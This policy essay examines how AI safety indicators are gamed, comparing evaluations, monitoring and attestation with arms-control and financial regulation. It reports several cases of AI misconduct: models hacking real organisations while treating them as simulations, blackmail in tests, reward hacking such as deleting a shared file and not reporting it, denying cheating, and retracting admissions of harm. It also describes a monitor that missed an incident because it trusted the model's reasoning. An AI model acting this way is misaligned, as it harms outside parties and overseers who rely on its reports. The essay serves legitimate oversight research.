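A developer can also lower a test score without changing much else. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using three tests, including the blackmail one. Each test gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers used models whose original training took place before the blackmail scenario was published, so the training data could not have included it.

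They gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22 per cent |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 15 per cent |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant also reasons about its ethics | About 3 per cent |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1 per cent |
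| A small set of conversations advising people who face ethical dilemmas | About 1 per cent |

The last two methods gave nearly the same score, but the model trained on advice did best overall in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misconduct. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common.

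Anthropic had used this kind of training on two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained differently.

This is a Goodhart effect that requires no deception by the model or bad faith by the developer. If a law set a maximum score on a known test, training on similar cases would be an obvious way to comply. A regulator could guard against this by keeping some tests secret and checking the result against different ones, but it would still learn only about the situations it had thought to include. Kutasov and colleagues likewise note that Opus 4.5's score of zero on their tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

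### Real systems mistaken for simulations

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

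Anthropic had first disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real but rarely did so while pursuing its task. Researchers showed the information it had received during the incident, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions, treated it as part of a simulation in 72 per cent, and did not address the question in the rest.

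The researchers also restarted the model just before it committed to its plan and added clearer signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet did stop the model from publishing the package by that route.

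Opus 4 behaved better when it concluded that a situation was a test, whereas in these incidents models behaved worse when they treated real systems as simulated. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a test score misleadingly good or bad. The statistician in Hennessy and Goodhart's model could correct for distorted data by subtracting a fixed amount, but a regulator would not know whether to add to a test score or subtract from it.

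Anthropic's tests before release had not warned of misconduct as serious as the Mythos 5 incident. The company has since built a simulation of the incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did this only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to tell how often they would do the same to a real target.

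Making a test more realistic helps, but it can also put outsiders at risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

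### What a cheating rate measures

Other tests use ordinary office and programming tasks, where misconduct is less dramatic and easier to count. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results for *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a weakness in how people set or score a task instead of doing it as intended. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

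The test has 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 per cent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1 per cent each |
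| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9 per cent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8 per cent |

Gray Swan developed none of these models, and it keeps its test questions private, which makes them harder to train on. The differences between models are also too large for luck to explain most of the ranking. But each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show how the cheating is distributed among them. A model that cheats in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the others averages 0.8 per cent, the same as a model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would want to know which kind of model it was buying.

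A cheating rate also depends on what the testers notice. The American standards agency NIST used a tool to search records of its own evaluations for cheating. It cautions that its figures reflect what the tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour. If a developer penalised a model in training for whatever such a tool flagged, the model might cheat less, or it might cheat in ways the tool misses.

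Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the larger claim that cheating on small tasks is a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. Some evidence supports this. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. OpenAI's agents were also looking for test answers when they broke into Hugging Face. A low cheating rate is less informative than a high one, because good behaviour in one setting need not carry over to others, as Kutasov and colleagues showed. Gemini 3.8 Flash's high rate is a reason not to give it important work unsupervised, but GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate is only weak evidence about what it would do with control of something dangerous.

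### Other evidence about a model's aims

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which records considerations that the action alone would not reveal. Anthropic's researchers say they trust this reasoning and the model's answers to questions more than their other methods, because they have more experience interpreting such text. But a model does not always write down everything that affects its choice, and it may write a justification for something it would have done anyway. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning misled Anthropic at first.

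Researchers can also question the model about its behaviour, but its answers, or self-reports, can depend on how the question is worded and who it is told will read them. During the Mythos 5 incident, the model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 per cent when researchers described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted a small chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent.

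Britain's AI Security Institute found something similar when it tested five leading models on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A model's self-report has the same weakness as a company's stated intention, since either can be reassuring without being true. An admission is stronger evidence than a denial, though a leading question can produce a false admission.

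Activations, the numbers inside a model as it runs, do not depend on what the model reports. Anthropic used two tools to interpret them. One describes activations in a paragraph, which can include false details. The other matches them to single words, which leaves a lot to interpretation. In the Mythos 5 case, findings from both tools weakly suggested that the model was sometimes less certain internally than its writing implied. This is a reason to investigate further, but it is too uncertain to support a penalty.

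Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system behaves like something with intentions. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a mark from 0 to 4 for each of five features:

- purpose, or keeping to a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipating consequences
- volition, or starting actions without instruction
- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan despite interruptions
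- coherence, or choosing steps that fit the goal

The system's level depends on its average mark, and higher levels call for closer oversight. For example, marks of 4, 3, 2, 3 and 3 average 3.0, which is just enough for the second-highest level. If the developer limits the system's memory and its mark for temporal commitment falls from 3 to 2, the average becomes 2.8 and the system drops a level. This need not be gaming, because the test is meant to give a lower mark to a system that really has become less persistent.

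The test measures how well a system pursues goals, not what those goals are. An agent that patiently defends a hospital's network and one that patiently attacks it could get the same score. The score may still help regulators decide which systems need human approval for important actions, and it might give a court some evidence about an agent's legal intent. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as a proposal that nobody has yet validated, and they warn that systems could behave differently under evaluation. Because higher levels bring more oversight, a developer would mainly be tempted to make a system look less purposeful than it is.

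Regulators could also read the standing instructions that a company writes for its model. These are easy to inspect, and some American and European policies already refer to them. However, the instructions are better evidence of what the company wants than of what the model will do. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found conflicting claims about how reliably such instructions control behaviour.

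### Monitoring as an alternative

If aims are this hard to measure, regulators might do better to ignore them and monitor what models do in use. People trust bank clerks partly because the bank records every transaction, which doesn't require examining the clerks' motives. If a model behaves well whenever it is monitored, then monitoring it constantly makes it safe enough. Volkswagen's test-detecting software would have been pointless if instruments had measured every car's exhaust continuously.

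Some of Anthropic's evidence supports this view. The company tested its current monitors and filters on records of the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Reliably caught the behaviour |
| Hacking filters used on Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters on automatic actions in Anthropic's coding tool | Would have blocked two |
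| Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Caught two but missed Mythos 5 |

The last kind of safeguard missed the most serious incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's explanations can repeat the model's mistakes, so it also has to check what the model did. The results for the other safeguards are encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it ran the tests.

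Monitoring also has to find rare events in a large volume of ordinary activity. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August. A wider search then covered 481 million transcripts and passed 9.2 million of them to a second stage. Suppose 100 runs in 100 million are harmful, and a monitor flags 99 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would produce 99 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so about one alert in a thousand would be correct. People or automated systems would have to check every alert, and quickly if the harm were still under way.

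Published cases cannot show how much monitors miss, because they include only cases that somebody noticed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception.

Anthropic's August risk report combined several kinds of evidence. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe, widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also relied on monitoring. It judged that safeguards were likely to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment was known or appeared only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" if it was unknown and pervasive.

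METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of alignment training or safeguards (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

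The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. They agreed that the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough damage. If so, the risk could rise as the models improve, even if the models' aims and the monitors stay the same, which is a problem for anyone who would rely on monitoring alone.

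The case for monitoring is strongest where people can stop an action in time or reverse it later. A developer that doesn't know a model's aims can still let it write software if people check the code before anyone runs it. The developer would need better evidence about those aims, or a reliable way to block the model's actions, before giving it control of a power grid, where damage might occur before anyone read the alert.

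## What the cases share, where they differ, and how indicators can be designed to fail less

Developers cannot measure a model's aims, just as governments could not read a rival's plans and supervisors could not foresee a bank's losses. Each group chose an observable proxy for what it cared about.

| Indicator | Target | Who measures it | How the governed party can respond | How failure came to light | Backstop |
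|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warship tonnage | Naval strength | Each navy | Build types with no total limit, or understate weight | Rivals could see new cruisers but not weigh them | Size and gun limits for each ship |
| Missile launchers | Nuclear striking power | The other side's satellites | Put more warheads on each missile | Flight tests | None in 1972 |
| Nuclear material accounts | Diversion to weapons | Plant operators, checked by inspectors | Work at undeclared sites | Inspections in Iraq after a war | Cameras and seals, with wider searches added later |
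| Risk-weighted capital | Ability to survive losses | Banks, often with their own models | Lower the risk estimates | Defaults in a crisis | Leverage ratio, in most countries added later |
| Systemic-bank score | Damage from a bank's failure | Banks, at year-end | Shrink in December | Researchers studied year-end changes | Supervisors' judgement |
| Listed chemicals | Chemical weapons | Governments, checked by inspectors | Use an unlisted poison | Poisonings | A ban based on purpose |
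| 60-day holding period | Banks' trading for themselves | Banks | Hold positions longer | Banks and their lawyers objected | A purpose test |
| Fill rates of orders | Spoofing | Exchanges | Let more large orders trade at unwanted prices | No clear failure so far | A jury weighs all the evidence |
| Laboratory emissions | Pollution on the road | Laboratories | Detect the test | Outside researchers drove the cars | On-road tests, added later |
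| Public safety promises | Careful conduct | Anyone who reads them | Promise less | Companies published weaker policies | State laws, in part |
| Training compute | Dangerous AI models | Developers | Get the same ability from less compute | A founder's disclosure | Individual designation in the EU, none in California |
| Capability thresholds | Dangerous AI models | Developers, with some outside review | Judge that the model falls short | Reviewers saw confidential evidence | Published risk reports |
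| Behavioural tests | A model's aims | Developers and outside testers | Train on similar cases | Break-ins at real organisations | Monitoring in use |

The indicator rarely revealed the failure. Iraq's accounts were in order and the diesel cars passed their tests. People learned of the problems from other sources, such as a war or portable instruments. A regulator that collects only the number in its rule will probably be among the last to learn that the number is no longer reliable.

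Much of the distortion occurred where the governed party did the measuring, as with cruiser weights and loan risks. But independent measurement was not enough either, since accurate satellite counts of silos did not capture the growth in warheads.

These cases can't show how often indicators fail, because a threshold that quietly does its job attracts little research.

### Four kinds of loss

SB 53 was under-inclusive because it did not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, while SALT II was over-inclusive because it counted some single-warhead missiles as having several warheads. Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so rule-makers have to decide which is worse.

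Behaviour can also move to places or times that nobody measures. Under the American Clean Air Act, some monitors sample the air only once every six days, on a published schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air near these monitors was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to arrange the difference. A stricter limit would not have fixed this, because it would still have been checked only on monitored days.

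The remaining loss is that of judgement, as people stop asking the question the number was supposed to answer. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives the example of limits on how long airline crews may be on duty. Once airlines had to log the hours, they tried to keep crews as close to the limit as possible, and crews may now be more overworked than before. An airline that checks only duty hours is no longer judging whether its pilots are tired.

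An AI model can likewise comply with a written policy in form only. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language model interpreted a policy for itself across 300 invented banking cases and could defer a case to a human reviewer. Of its deferrals, 27 per cent looked compliant but gave a reviewer too little to act on. The share fell to 7 per cent when fixed rules outside the model decided many of the clear-cut cases. Much of that fall came from the scoring, because the fixed rules produced deferrals from templates that automatically got full marks. The rules took decisions away from the model but did not improve its judgement, and about 41 per cent of the deferrals it still wrote itself gave a reviewer too little to act on.

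### When stronger rewards lower total value

Economists have a standard model of why effort moves to whatever is measured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Rewarding a measured task makes the worker try harder at it and give less attention to the others. The paper's main example is paying teachers by test scores, which critics say would make teachers drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

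A legal duty with a penalty has the same effect as a reward. Imagine a safety team at an AI company that divides its week between lowering the model's score on a known misconduct test, which a regulator can measure, and looking for dangers that no test covers. The team chooses *m* measured and *u* unmeasured hours to maximise

(30 + *b*)*m* + 30*u* − ½(*m*² + *u*² + *mu*)

where *b* is the reward for each measured hour. The 30s stand for the satisfaction that staff get from either kind of work. The *mu* term means that an hour on one task is more tiring the more time they spend on the other. The public needs both kinds of work, so its benefit is *m* × *u*.

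| Reward *b* | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Total hours | Public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| 7.5 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 450 |
| 15 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 400 |
| 22.5 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 250 |
| 30 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

A small reward leaves the public better off than no reward. Doubling it cancels the gain, and larger rewards leave the public worse off than none, even though the team works longer as the reward grows. A regulator who saw only the measured work would think the largest reward was the most successful.

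Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a case in which an hour of work is equally tiring whichever task the worker does. Any reward for the measured task then draws all effort to it, and if the other task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. They use this to explain why home-remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common. Homeowners have no good way to measure a builder's attention to detail. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, and their contracts often include rewards for finishing on time.

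The conclusion changes if doing one task makes the other easier, because rewarding the first then encourages both. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this happens with some AI training but not all. Training on ethical advice improved behaviour beyond the tests, while training on scenarios similar to the tests did not.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that rewarding something other than the employer's real objective generally distorts effort, even for a worker who does not mind risk. The amount of distortion depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Where the relationship is poor, an employer can restrict competing activities instead of raising the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For example, an AI company could have a separate team look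 for unknown dangers, with no bonus tied to any score.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) puts an AI agent in the worker's place. Training rewards the qualities that an evaluation covers, so the agent neglects the others. The paper argues that this gets worse as agents gain tools, because tools interact. If every tool and every pair of tools can go wrong in its own way, an agent with 5 tools has 15 things to check (5 tools and 10 pairs), while an agent with 50 has 1,275 (50 tools and 1,225 pairs). Testers who can run three checks per tool would cover everything in the smaller agent but only 12 per cent in the larger one. The argument assumes that each check covers only one tool or pair. A good test of the finished work might cover many interactions at once, so coverage may fall more slowly.

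### Several indicators and a crude backstop

Using several measures can reduce the pressure on any one of them. *The more the merrier?* (Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues, 2021) uses 2006 figures for 76 large banks to test which simple rules would have identified those that failed in the financial crisis. It compares single ratios with a combined rule that flags a bank if its leverage ratio, risk-weighted capital ratio or stable funding ratio falls below a set threshold. The stable funding ratio compares a bank's reliable long-term funding with what its assets require.

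| Rule that catches 85 per cent of failures | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio | Stable funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio alone | 5.00 per cent | – | – |
| Risk-weighted ratio alone | – | 9.04 per cent | – |
| Stable funding ratio alone | – | – | 109 per cent |
| All three together | 4.15 per cent | 5.52 per cent | 76 per cent |

The combined rule flagged fewer healthy banks by mistake, even with a lower threshold for each ratio. It had no advantage over the leverage ratio alone when the aim was to catch fewer than 80 per cent of failures. Using several indicators together is therefore most useful where missing a case would be very harmful, as with dangerous AI. The evidence comes from a single crisis, though the results for 2005 were similar.

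The same data can be used to test Goodhart's law. The risk-weighted ratio, which regulators already enforced, was the worst predictor of failure, and the leverage ratio was the best. In North America, where regulators had also enforced a leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio. Buckmann and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with Goodhart's law but add that the regions may have faced different risks.

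Extra indicators help only if they fail for different reasons. Manheim points out that testing students in more subjects achieves nothing if they cheat on every test. Five behavioural tests would have a similar weakness if a model could recognise all five as tests.

A backstop should therefore depend on different information from the main indicator. Training compute, for example, could back up capability tests. Models trained with a very large amount of compute would need safeguards whatever their test scores, so the rule would cover those that hid their abilities. The rule would also burden some harmless large models, much as the leverage ratio burdens building societies that hold safe mortgages, and it would miss capable models trained with little compute.

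### Averages, surprise and secrecy

Averaging over time makes it harder to benefit from good behaviour on a few measured days, as banks did in December. But it requires frequent measurement, because gaps in the record can hide a lot of bad behaviour. Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) reports a finding by the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency that soot rose by about 4 per cent when some daily monitors went offline, and by 9 per cent at sites that collect data every third day.

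Averages are better at measuring harm that builds up gradually, such as the harm from soot, than at measuring rare disasters. An AI agent that sabotages a power station on one day of the year and behaves well on the other 364 would still score very well on average.

Unannounced checks cost less than constant ones. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, a study of American nursing homes, found that homes put in less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approaches, and that patients' survival follows the same pattern. In the study's model, making inspections unpredictable raised effort as much as holding 10 per cent more of them, a useful but modest gain.

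Announced inspections can work too. Ontario Trucking Association's *Announced Truck Inspection Campaigns Make Lasting Gains* describes research based on nearly 10 million truck inspections, in which large firms improved before an announced campaign and the effect lasted for weeks afterwards. The results may differ because a repaired brake stays repaired for a while, whereas nursing care has to be provided every day. By the same logic, an announced inspection might get an AI company to fix a security flaw, but would be a poor way to find out whether staff read their monitoring alerts.

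Keeping a test's content secret makes it harder to game, but Manheim warns that secrecy becomes less effective as people work out what evaluators reward. He recommends using a secret measure once and then replacing it. Secrecy also makes a rule seem less fair and gives officials more room to favour someone. With AI, the model may also recognise a test that its developer did not expect.

### Who chooses and pays the measurer

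Of these remedies, independent measurement has the best evidence, which comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants that had to have private auditors measure their pollution. When plants chose and paid their own auditors, as they normally did, 29 per cent of reports falsely showed pollution below the limit, often only just below it.

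For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency also made surprise visits to repeat measurements, with a 20 per cent chance of checking any reading. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, and the plants then reduced their pollution, with the dirtiest plants making the largest cuts.

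Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at once and reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from choosing more honest auditors. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Honest measurement also cost more. Ordinary plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, usually less than a proper one would have cost.

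AI evaluation still resembles Gujarat's old audit system in some respects. For example, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report. A government could assign evaluators to AI companies and pay the evaluators from a levy on the industry. Gujarat's surprise checks would be harder to copy. A second inspector can sample the same chimney to check the first reading, but repeating a behavioural test may only repeat its mistakes.

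### Purpose clauses and the power to update

A law can state its purpose, so that courts have grounds to apply it to someone who has obeyed only its wording. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends this for laws with compute thresholds. It notes that purpose clauses have influenced important court decisions, but that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by making purpose part of the ban. Either approach makes a rule less predictable, since a company can't be sure that staying below the threshold is enough to comply.

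Other gaps require a change to the rule. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there as the A800 and H800. The Commerce Department covered these chips in a new rule in October 2023 and waived the usual 30-day wait before it took effect. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that if companies redesigned a chip around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day", but the new rule had come a year after the original restrictions.

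Faster updates have drawbacks too. American agencies normally have to invite public comments before they change a rule, which gives people a chance to point out mistakes. Companies also find it hard to plan a training run if the threshold could move before they finish. Regular reviews are slower and safer, but *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that American agencies often treat them as a formality.

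Manheim suggests setting a review date when a measure is adopted and listing events that would bring the review forward. For SB 53, one such event could be the release of a model below the compute threshold that performs as well as those above it. He also recommends "pre-gaming", in which the designers of a measure try to work out how they would cheat it before anyone else does. Designers can take this too far, because closing every loophole may mean dictating exactly how people do their work.

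### Checking actions instead of reasoning

A different approach is to leave an AI agent's reasoning alone and check certain facts before it acts. Hospitals do not monitor what a doctor thinks about a prescription, but for some drugs the doctor needs a valid licence and a check for dangerous interactions. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a similar system of *attestation*, meaning confirmation by an independent source, for consequential actions by AI agents:

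1. The agent declares what it wants to do and receives a random identifier for that request.
2. It asks separate systems to confirm the necessary facts. Each one replies with a digitally signed statement that includes the identifier and an expiry time.
3. A gatekeeper program checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule to the facts.
4. If the request passes, the gatekeeper carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses. It records the decision in a log that reveals any later tampering.

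To release new software, for example, an agent might need proof that automated tests had passed and covered at least 80 per cent of the code, approval from two reviewers, and a scan showing no serious security flaws. The agent cannot forge any of these because it does not have the signing keys. The gatekeeper applies the same rule whether or not the agent identifies the situation as a test, which avoids much of the problem of evaluation awareness.

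Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. An agent could request a permitted action for a bad reason, or divide a harmful plan into steps that each pass. A signature shows who confirmed a fact but doesn't prove that the fact is true. Someone must also decide in advance which actions need confirmation, and collecting confirmations takes too long for routine work. The conditions are themselves indicators, so an agent could reach 80 per cent coverage with tests that check almost nothing.

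Agents must also be unable to act except through the gatekeeper. Attestation would not have kept Claude Mythos 5 or OpenAI's agents out of real systems if they could bypass it. The proposal has a working prototype and worked examples, but it has not yet been tested against an agent that is trying to misbehave.

### Where the analogies with AI break down

The earlier cases are a better guide to AI companies than to AI models. A developer that grades its own model and loses money if the model fails has incentives much like those of a bank that estimates its own risks. Lessons about who should do the measuring therefore apply fairly well to AI developers.

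Lessons from arms control about what to measure apply less well to AI, partly because AI models, unlike missiles, can learn from published tests and recognise new ones. Arms inspectors also had to worry only about the other government misleading them, whereas an AI model can distort a result that its developer then reports honestly.

Banks have decades of data on defaults, which let Behn and colleagues check German banks' estimates. No such record exists for AI catastrophes. If catastrophes happened at random and at a constant rate, three years without one would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate above about one a year. Ruling out a rate above one in fifty years would take about 150 years without a catastrophe. AI will not stay the same for that long, so regulators have to learn from near misses and small incidents, which they can do only if companies report them.

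AI indicators also go out of date faster. The first American threshold for supercomputers lasted three years, and the original Basel risk weights lasted sixteen before Basel II replaced them. Anthropic dropped one threshold for automated research in February 2026, and by November outsiders were disputing whether its models had crossed the replacement. The experiment in Gujarat ran for two years, during which factory chimneys and the instruments for measuring them changed very little. A two-year trial of AI auditing might produce good evidence about models that are no longer in use.
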